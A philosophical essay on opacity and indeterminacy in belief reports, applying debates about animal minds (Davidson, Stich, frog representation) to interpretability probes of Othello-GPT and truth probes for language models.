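Davidson (1982) adds in *Rational Animals* that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? If the report is notional, swapping the descriptions could make a true report false, but nothing the dog does seems to favour either description. Davidson treats opacity as a test of whether we are ascribing an attitude. If we say "believes" and do not care which description follows, he doubts that we are still talking about belief.

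Some critics took Davidson to be arguing that what we cannot verify does not exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* rejects that interpretation, on the grounds that he meant the test only to undermine our confidence in reports of what animals believe. Even so, his example is weaker than it looks. If an older tree stood beside the oak, the dog would presumably still bark at the oak, since dogs show no sign of attending to the age of trees. That behavior would count against "the oldest tree in sight" as a description of what the dog believes. Several philosophers have answered Davidson in a similar way, proposing that we study what an animal can discriminate and stipulate that our words attribute no more than that. This narrows the choice of descriptions, but "that oak", "that tree" and "the tall thing straight ahead" may all fit everything the dog does.

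A relational report, "the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it", seems to avoid choosing a description under which the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replies that it spares us from saying how the dog picks out the tree, but still implies that the dog picks it out somehow. He doubts that the dog can think of it even as a tree, because that would require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. He admits that there is no fixed list of these beliefs. Without one, it is hard to say why a dog that knows how trees look and that cats climb them knows too little to think of something as a tree.

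Davidson's main argument is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. He takes surprise as a sign of that concept, because someone who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket realises that he believed something false. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, answers with an experiment in which five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one. If the infants were surprised, then surprise does not require language. She also argues that opacity itself does not show that belief needs language. Even if sentences and beliefs are both opaque, an animal might have beliefs in an internal code that it cannot speak.

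### Fido's bone

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) thinks the predicate is a bigger problem than the name. Fido sees his master bury a bone and paws at the spot. He recognises ordinary bones, but he would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soya. He also has no idea what bones do in a body. We would not say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones.

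David Armstrong suggested that reports about animals are transparent, and that it might take "generations of work by animal psychologists" to discover exactly what a dog believes. Stich first replies that Armstrong needs more than transparency in the usual sense. Transparency would let us swap one name of Fido's master for another, but Armstrong also has to swap "bone" for a predicate that is true of the same things, and no reading of an English belief report allows that. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class, and suppose the people who will audit it happen to be exactly those who have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. Nobody would conclude that Jones believes that the chairman has witnessed such a birth.

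Armstrong could invent a verb that permits such swaps, and Stich defines one for him. But using the new verb still presupposes that some notional report about Fido is true and that we merely have not found it. If psychologists finished their work and listed the shapes, textures and chemical flavours that an object must have for Fido to treat it as a bone, "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" would still be wrong for the reasons already given. "Fido believes that there is an object with this geometry and this organic chemistry in front of him" would be worse, because Fido knows no chemistry. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who has catalogued every input that activates a feature does not yet have a label for it.

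Stich concludes that we can say what a creature believes only if its beliefs largely match our own. Fido has states that interact with perception and desire as beliefs do, but we have no sentence that reports their content. Our concept of belief does not settle whether these states are beliefs, and on whether animals have beliefs Stich quotes his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thinks the concept also leaves the question unsettled for "automata" whose stock of belief-like states is very different from ours.

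*Thoughts Animals Can Think* uses the name "specificity argument" for the worry that we cannot state the beliefs of an animal without language precisely enough for the attribution to make sense. It answers this partly with Stalnaker's theory, which seems well suited to such animals because it treats the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, and these sets contain no words. But the set of worlds in which the cat went up that oak differs from the set in which it went up the oldest tree in sight, so we still have to choose which set to attribute to the dog.

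Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, argue that we can sometimes know that an animal has beliefs before we know which ones. An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest, and the smell alone predicts what it will do. A piping plover can learn which people are harmless, but once it has classified someone near its nest as a predator, it always feigns a broken wing. Beliefs are less closely tied to any one action. One person who believes the sun is shining goes to the beach, while another, who worries about skin cancer, stays home. Starzak and Newen look for this flexibility across many situations and allow that it comes in degrees. That seems the right kind of evidence that an animal has beliefs, but we need another kind to choose between two descriptions of the oak when we report what the dog believes.

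### What the frog snaps at

A frog snaps at flies and also at pellets that an experimenter moves past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Does the state that triggers the snap represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing? In a pond, all three descriptions fit nearly the same objects.

The frog also snaps at moving pellets, which are small dark moving things but not flies. This behaviour is compatible with either content, which is the disjunction problem again. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if its state represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things. We cannot decide between the two from a record of the frog's responses alone, so we also need a theory of what makes a response an error.

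An obvious candidate is evolution, since frogs have this reflex because it fed their ancestors. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection is sensitive to how many flies a frog eats but not to "what description you eat them under". If flies and small dark moving things reliably coincided in the ancestral pond, selection for catching one was also selection for catching the other. The phrase "selected for detecting" is therefore transparent even for predicates, if they reliably coincide, so Fodor thought it could not explain how a state represents something as a fly. The objection also applies to training. If two predicates are true of the same items throughout a network's training data, the network earns the same score whichever one it tracks.

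Fodor's own theory determines what a state represents by how its causes depend on one another. Flies trigger the snap only because small dark moving things do. If flies turned white, dark specks would still trigger it, but if dark specks stopped triggering it, flies would no longer trigger it either. So the frog represents a small dark moving thing, and snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. Karen Neander reached a similar conclusion from the science of vision, which explains the frog's behaviour by how its visual system processes size, shape and movement. On her account, a frog misrepresents when that system malfunctions, not when an experimenter fools it.

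Ruth Millikan instead works out what the signal represents by looking at what uses it. Snapping helped frogs survive only when what they caught was nourishing, so the signal represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. Fred Dretske, in a 1986 article on misrepresentation, thought that if a detector has a single fixed trigger, nothing determines whether it represents the trigger or the food. He argued that a creature determinately represents something only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because then there is no single trigger that its state could represent instead.

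I know of no experiment on frogs that would settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, because they could agree about everything a frog will do. They disagree about whether the content of the frog's representation should explain why snapping succeeds or how the eye works. The sentence "The frog represents that thing as a fly" is therefore transparent for "that thing", which we can replace with any other term for the same object, but indeterminate for "a fly" until we choose a theory.

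### Dretske's three orders

Dretske had earlier proposed a scale, based on his theory of information, of how finely a state's content distinguishes between predicates. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that we specify a signal's content with a sentence that describes the condition on which the signal lawfully depends. Suppose that every F is also G, and that a state has the content that something is F. The state may still lack the content that the thing is G. Philosophers call a state's being about something its intentionality, and a state has a higher order of intentionality if it can lack the second content even when the link between F and G is tighter.

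- **First order: every F is G by coincidence.** A doorbell carries the information that somebody is at the door. If all of today's callers happen to be left-handed, it does not carry the information that somebody left-handed is there.
- **Second order: every F is G by a law of nature.** Water expands when it freezes, so any signal that carries the information that the water in a pipe is freezing also carries the information that it is expanding. A householder, however, can believe the first without believing the second.
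- **Third order: every F is G by logic, mathematics or meaning.** A diner can believe that the bill comes to 221 pounds without believing that it comes to 13 times 17 pounds.

Dretske held that ordinary signals have the first order of intentionality and beliefs have the third. These orders concern predicates, so we cannot tell from a state's order whether we may swap "Superman" for "Clark Kent" when describing it.

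A successful probe alone does not establish even the first order, because its data may include no F that is not G. Researchers can supply Fs that are not G more easily in text than in a pond, because a passage can describe water that shrinks as it freezes, so they can test for the second order as well. But no consistent passage describes a bill of 221 pounds that is not 13 times 17 pounds. At the third order, only a difference in how the model handles the two wordings could show that it represents one and not the other.

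### Asking a language model

We could give a language model Malcolm's story, mention that the oak is the oldest tree in sight, and ask where the dog thinks the cat is. We could then repeat the question with each description of the tree. Davidson's difficulty seems to disappear, because the model can accept one description and reject another. A model trained on human writing can also state the ordinary facts about trees and bones that Fido doesn't know, so it appears to meet Stich's requirement of a shared background. We know less about whether the states behind the model's sentences work like beliefs, though Stich was prepared to grant that Fido's states do.

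One problem is that the question supplies the description. Once we ask, a model that had represented the tree only as an oak can work out from the story that the oak is the oldest tree. Its "yes" shows what it can infer now. A researcher who wants to know what it represented earlier must examine its activations from before the question.

Another problem is that a model's answers can vary with the prompt. Chalmers suggests that a model which gives a stable answer, right or wrong, plausibly has a belief, whereas one whose answer depends on the phrasing makes different judgements at different times. He compares the second case to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. The comparison is reasonable when the change of phrasing is irrelevant, but if the new phrasing replaces one name with another, opacity would also explain the different answers, just as it explains why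 Lois answers differently about Superman and Clark Kent even though her beliefs are stable.

Having a language does not remove all indeterminacy. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is one there is the other, so the speaker's assent and dissent fit both translations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is correct.

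### Does a model believe or refer at all?

Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), warned against saying that a bare language model knows or believes things. If we ask it who first walked on the Moon, it outputs "Neil Armstrong", but on his account we have really asked which words are likely to come next in human writing. A program that only continues text cannot check its output against the world, as a believer can check a belief. The objection is weaker when a model can look something up or run a test and then revise its answer.

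On Shanahan's view, "the model believes that Armstrong walked on the Moon" is false, and it stays false if we call Armstrong the commander of Apollo 11. Substitution is harmless here only because the attribution was already false. If "the model represents a as F" is shorthand for a claim about which words the model assigns a high probability, the position of "a" is opaque, because a model may give "Neil Armstrong" a high probability and "the commander of Apollo 11" a low one, although both refer to the same man.

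In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take the comparison with a library seriously before they argue against it. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to him because someone once wrote the original, and they show how even a model's new sentences could derive their meaning this way. New names are harder to explain this way. They told GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the third estate, sat on the body that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, though it presumably never did so in the training data.

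They explain the output by supposing that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to be equivalent to "Robespierre". According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions. The predictive success that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports is more evidence of this kind.

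Davidson would have wanted more than successful prediction. He imagined an observer who explains a heat-seeking missile's path by its desire to destroy an aeroplane. The observer predicts well but is wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar suggestion, that a model's words get their meaning from its makers' intentions. They argue that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd, in their view, if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.

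The example is weaker than they allow. The famous pamphlet fits the Abbé Sieyès, author of *What Is the Third Estate?*, better than Robespierre, and Sieyès died in old age. The model may have made a mistake about Robespierre, or it may not yet have chosen anyone when it wrote the first sentences. Regenerating the text from that point many times would help show which, since a model that had already chosen Robespierre should keep naming him.

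Lederman and Mahowald do not discuss substitution, but interpretationism has a fairly clear consequence for it. The model wants the user to work out that Marion Starlight is Robespierre, but not that Robespierre is Robespierre, since wanting that would explain nothing about the clues. So the position of "a" is *opaque* wherever the choice of name affects how well the report explains behaviour. Where it has no effect, as with the dog's "that oak" and "that tree", the choice is *indeterminate*.

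Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) starts from externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on their history and surroundings. People today can refer to Shakespeare because a chain of speakers connects them to him, and Cappelen and Dever argue that similar facts outside an AI system determine what its states are about. On one of their proposals, a text gets its meaning from the reader's understanding of it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising defence of the library view, but object that letters blown into the sand by the wind would then seem to mean something too.

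If a model's state is about Robespierre because of its history, it is about him whatever we call him. So when "the model represents a as F" reports only which thing the state is about, it is *transparent* for "a", meaning that we can replace "a" with another term for the same thing without changing whether the report is true. But externalism does not imply that every report is of this kind. Kripke did much to show that names refer through historical chains, but he declined to draw any conclusion about substitution in belief reports.

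Chalmers accepts externalism for what he calls wide content, which depends on the environment. He adds narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. He uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. A person on Earth and a duplicate there could be alike inside, although one has beliefs about H2O and the other about XYZ. Two networks with identical weights and activations, one trained on each planet, would share their narrow content even if their words referred to different liquids. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

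This suggests that the answer differs for wide and narrow content, although Chalmers does not say so. For wide content, the position of "a" is *transparent* if a name contributes only the thing it names. For narrow content, it is *opaque* whenever the network handles two names for the same thing differently, because that difference is internal. The researcher must then describe the narrow content in words, and "the clear liquid around here" is only one of several descriptions that might fit.

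Chalmers's generalised attitudes widen the range of cases to include the map-like states of a mouse or a bee, whose content he would specify as a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds rather than a sentence. His simplest case is a thermostat. Nothing seems to favour a report about the temperature over one about how far the thermostat's metal strip has bent, so the predicate is *indeterminate*, as it was for the frog. The content of a generalised attitude may be too coarse to make any one wording right.

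## Othello: "black" or "mine"

Interpretability researchers can supply new inputs more easily than biologists who study frogs, and can also change an internal state exactly as they choose. Both advantages helped in a disagreement about a small network that learned the board game Othello. One team described what the network represents with the predicates "black" and "white", and another preferred "mine" and "theirs".

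### Probing for black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

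*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a network, Othello-GPT, trained on nothing but such lists. It is built like a language model, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, but its vocabulary is 60 squares, such as A4 and H6 (the other four are full from the start). The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, and never told it about the board, the colours or whose turn it was. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. A second copy, whose training games never began with one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well on games that included that opening, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

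Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of processing, which can combine the numbers in non-linear ways, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. On an untrained network these probes were still wrong on about a quarter of the squares, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy on Othello-GPT. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

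They also tested whether the network uses this information. They chose a disc and repeatedly adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the adjustment cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

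### Probing for mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that led him to use labels other than "black" and "white". With black to move, the neuron responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2. With white to move, it responded to a black disc on D1 together with a white disc on E2. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so Nanda called the discs of whichever player was to move "mine".

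He then trained a linear probe for "black" and "white" using only positions with black to move, and it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on positions with white to move, once he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels on all moves. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached 75 per cent accuracy at the best layer, and non-linear probes reached 98.7 per cent. With "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 per cent.

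The 75 per cent accuracy is about what we should expect from a probe that identifies empty squares but picks the colour of each disc at random. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time, so discs fill 47 per cent of the squares on average. Picking their colours at random would get half of them wrong, giving an accuracy of about 76 per cent.

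The new labels also made intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector from the linear probe to the activations at each layer, whereas the earlier method adjusted the activations step by step. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. They also found a sign of the relative labels in the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. At each step, some heads drew only on the moves of the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's.

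Later research has extended the finding to other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)* reports that linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" work on networks of several sizes, even one with a single layer and a single attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis (2025)* describes seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and gives more evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

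### Four possibilities for one square

Suppose a square holds a disc. There are then four combinations of the player to move and the colour of the disc:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Is it black? | Is it mine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Yes | Yes |
| Black | White | No | No |
| White | Black | Yes | No |
| White | White | No | Yes |

When black is to move, "black" and "mine" apply to the same discs, so any probe gets the same score under either label. When white is to move, "black" applies to the same discs as "theirs", so Nanda could reuse his first probe on white's turns by swapping its answers.

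Once the data include both players' turns, the predicates "black" and "mine" differ. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. This is the negation of the exclusive-or of "the disc is mine" and "black is to move". The exclusive-or of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true.

No linear probe can compute this function from those two facts alone. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and 0 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and 0 if white is. A linear probe computes *am + bt + c* for some fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and answers "black" if the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, it must satisfy these conditions:

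- Black to move, black disc: *a + b + c* is positive.
- Black to move, white disc: *b + c* is not positive.
- White to move, black disc: *c* is positive.
- White to move, white disc: *a + c* is not positive.

The two conditions for black discs add up to *a + b + 2c* > 0, and the two for white discs add up to *a + b + 2c* ≤ 0, so no values of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy all four. A non-linear probe can satisfy them, and Nanda suggests that the original probes detected who was to move and whose disc it was, and then combined the two.

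The proof assumes that the probe has access only to *m* and *t*. An activation of 512 numbers could have had a separate direction for colour, and a linear probe for "black" would then have succeeded. The probe's failure is therefore evidence about Othello-GPT, not only about linear probes.

Whether "Othello-GPT represents this disc as black" is true depends on what representing requires. If the activations need only carry information about the disc's colour, the sentence is true, because the colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If a linear probe must be able to recover the property, the sentence is false, because the probe can recover "mine" but not "black". But it is a hypothesis that networks store properties linearly. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be called a non-linear representation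 of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Othello-GPT's attention heads give an independent reason to prefer "mine", since they already separate the current player's moves from the opponent's.

### Why co-extensive predicates score alike

If two predicates are co-extensive on a dataset, any probe will get the same score for both on that dataset, as the first two rows of the table illustrate.

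To prove this, let *x* be an item in the dataset and *h(x)* the network's activation when it processes *x*. For a predicate F, let F(*x*) be 1 if F is true of *x* and 0 otherwise. Training and scoring a probe for F requires only the list of pairs (*h(x)*, F(*x*)). Suppose G is co-extensive with F on the dataset. Then F(*x*) equals G(*x*) for every item, so F and G have the same list. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, therefore produces the same probe with the same score.

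The proof is almost trivial, but it applies to linear and non-linear probes at every layer and to every way of computing a score from the labels. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not help either, because the labels are still the same.

Some pairs of predicates would never label an item differently. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move. One kind is a move out of turn, one that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. The probes identified these moves accurately. By the rules of Othello, a move is out of turn exactly when a disc of the opponent's on that empty square would trap some of mine and a disc of mine there would trap none of theirs. This second description does not mention turns, but no Othello position could show that the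 activations represent a move under one description and not the other.

A probe's perfect score may not distinguish two predicates even when the data do. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this for AUROC, a common score that measures how reliably a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it praises the food and 0 otherwise. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + N/2. The second probe gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 1/2 to every other review. Both probes therefore rank the reviews perfectly for service, even though the second probe's output also depends on whether the review praises the food. To detect the difference, a researcher has to compare reviews that agree about the service but disagree about the food.

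### What wider data can settle

Klein also measured how much this matters in practice, using real restaurant reviews and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. In one training set, opinions of service and food agreed 90 per cent of the time. Nine probes for opinions of the service were statistically as accurate as the best one. When people rewrote only a review's comments on the food, these probes' service scores moved by 54 to 83 per cent of the usual gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions were independent in the training data, the most accurate probes' scores moved by 2 to 28 per cent of that gap.

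The training data mattered more than any natural link between the two properties. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but probes for negative opinions came to depend on them when Klein chose training reviews in which those words went with negative opinions. *From Isolation to Entanglement (2025)* found that probes identified known concepts well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5. The two results are consistent, since two properties that agree in 90 per cent of a balanced dataset have a correlation of 0.8.

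*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether simpler facts about the moves could explain the probes' scores. "The disc that black placed" and "the disc that is black now" apply to different discs as soon as one disc changes colour. Garg built a baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored later changes of colour. It correctly classified 80 per cent of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 74 per cent for a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations. For "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the baseline reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. So the activations must contain information about changes of colour, and the description "placed by the player to move" does not fit them.

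Nanda and colleagues labelled black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered steps and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered ones. This usually matches whose turn it is. However, as Cao and colleagues note, a player with no legal move misses a turn. The transcripts list only squares, so they do not record the missed turn, and afterwards each player moves on the steps that used to be the opponent's. "Belongs to the player to move" and "belongs to the player who normally moves on this step" are then true of different discs. A researcher could test the probes on these positions alone, where the right answer depends on which description is used.

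Each of these tests begins with a rival description that somebody has thought of. Klein accepts that passing such a test leaves open how a probe responds to properties that nobody has examined. In response to a similar worry, *Representation in large language models (2025)* argues that a successful probe is still informative, because even if the activations most directly track a correlated property, they carry information about the one we named. That is true, but they also carry information about every other predicate that is co-extensive with it on the data, so the argument gives us no reason to choose one of them for the label.

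### What interventions can settle

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions. The Othello interventions show that the network uses the information the probes found, but they are weaker evidence about whether we should describe that information in terms of "black" or "mine".

At any one position, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "theirs" or from "theirs" to "mine", depending on whose turn it is. Either description picks out the same change to the board, with the same resulting legal moves. We would therefore expect the error rates of 0.12 and 0.10 whether the network represents colour or ownership. Chalmers cites the original experiments as evidence that the system has attitudes to propositions such as *there is a black tile on e4*. The interventions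 make it more plausible that the system has some attitude about e4, but they support attributing *the tile on e4 belongs to the player to move* just as well.

The vector that Nanda and colleagues added gives some reason to prefer "mine". Adding it always turns a disc into one that belongs to the player to move. If we called it the "black" vector, we would have to say that it produces black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's.

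A researcher could separate the two descriptions more directly by changing only the part of the activation that encodes whose turn it is. If the network stores colours and combines them with the turn to predict a move, its predictions should switch to the other player's legal moves. If it stores "mine" and "theirs", its predictions should stay the same, because those labels already determine which moves are legal.

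Both descriptions may be incomplete. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that networks trained on Othello group boards by their legal next moves, a grouping that ignores many differences between boards. They further trained several pre-trained networks on small, artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

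This method measures what a network easily learns from new data, not what its activations already contain, so the result does not contradict the 99.6 per cent accuracy of the linear probes. It also cannot help us choose between "black" and "mine", because it considers only whether two games lead to the same board, not how we label the discs. Vafa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the result does not depend on the researcher's choice of labels.

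Nanda and colleagues had already found that the board only partly explains how Othello-GPT predicts legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the network often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Yet changing the board representation in the second half of the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use the board even when it also has a quicker way of finding legal moves.

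Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so "mine" can only mean "belonging to the player to move" here, although the word suggests that the network is one of the players. Probes could distinguish "belonging to the network" from "belonging to the player to move" in a network that played one side in each game, sometimes black and sometimes white, and also predicted its opponent's replies. On the opponent's turns, the discs of the player to move would not be the network's own.

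The disputed terms in this case are all predicates, so the case does not show whether one name can be substituted for another. Nobody has disputed the name "A4" in "Othello-GPT represents A4 as mine". The transcripts use only one word for each square, so the network never receives a second name for A4 that it could treat differently, as Lois treats "Clark Kent" differently from "Superman".

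## Truth probes: "true" or "generally accepted"

Since 2022, researchers have built probes meant to show which sentences a language model takes to be true, because a model can output a falsehood while its activations carry the right answer. But they mostly train and test these probes on sentences whose truth people have already settled, and among those sentences, "true" and "generally accepted" apply to nearly the same ones. We therefore can't tell from a probe's score which predicate to use, just as we can't choose between "black" and "mine" by testing a probe of Othello-GPT only on black's turns.

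### Probing with and without labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model must keep track of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this a misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they took the true sentences from a table of facts and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a language model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network on these activations to classify the sentence as true or false.

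They always tested this probe on a topic left out of its training, so it could not succeed just by learning, for example, what true sentences about cities look like. Its average accuracy was 71 per cent with one language model and 83 per cent with another. When they showed the first model a few solved examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it did little better than chance.

People cannot label sentences whose truth they do not know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a method that needs no labels. They turned each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", of which one must be true and the other false. From each activation they subtracted the average for all texts ending in the same word, so that the probe would not simply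 detect "Yes" and "No". They then trained a linear probe to output a number between 0 and 1 for each text, meant as the probability that it is true. If *p* is the output for the "Yes" text and *q* the output for the "No" text, training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could do this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe unless one output is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

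The loss does not depend on which answer is correct. A probe that outputs 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading each probe and reported the more accurate one. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower the probe's. We would expect this if the probe detected what the model takes to be true. Burns and colleagues based the method on the claim that few other features of a language model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is.

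### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. The original sentences included very few negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probe classified only 37 to 41 per cent of these correctly, which is worse than guessing. When they added the affirmative facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

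It is unclear what the probes trained without negations had learned. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored negation would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same label as "The earth orbits the sun", and its accuracy would fall to about 18 per cent. The actual probes scored between these two figures, so neither description fits them well.

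The method without labels did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs consisting of a plain sentence and its negation, and the probes reached a low loss but only 50 to 57 per cent accuracy. Fifty is the lowest possible score, because the better of the two readings is kept. At two of the three layers, the average output was above 0.96 for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. These probes had mostly learned to detect "not", which gives just as low a loss as detecting truth, even though subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this.

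### What else fits the labels

More negated sentences in the training data would probably have produced better probes. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it is harder to rule out other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. Researchers can only use sentences that they can label confidently and whose truth or falsity the model could have learned. This excludes "France is hexagonal", which is too vague, and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage, which are too controversial. Of the sentences that remain, the true ones, unlike the false ones, are also believed by most Westerners, accepted by scientists and easily verified online.

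Azaria and Mitchell got their scientific facts by asking ChatGPT for ones "that are well known to humans". Levinstein and Herrmann found that the sentences labelled as true included the claim that humans have five senses. Most people would agree, but physiologists usually count more, including the sense of balance. A probe for "commonly believed" would therefore match this label better than a probe for "true".

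Researchers could use well-known misconceptions to separate "true" from "believed by most people". Separating "true" from "accepted by scientists" is much harder, because researchers label scientific claims by checking what scientists accept.

Training without labels does not eliminate the rivals either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks it can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, let *h* be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with *p* = *h* and *q* = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is (*h* − *h*)², which is 0, and the second is also 0 because either *p* or *q* is 0. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could compute *h*.

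Their experiments show that training often finds probes of this kind. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50 per cent, and many of them detected perfectly which word had been added. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, although the prompt did not include her opinion of those texts.

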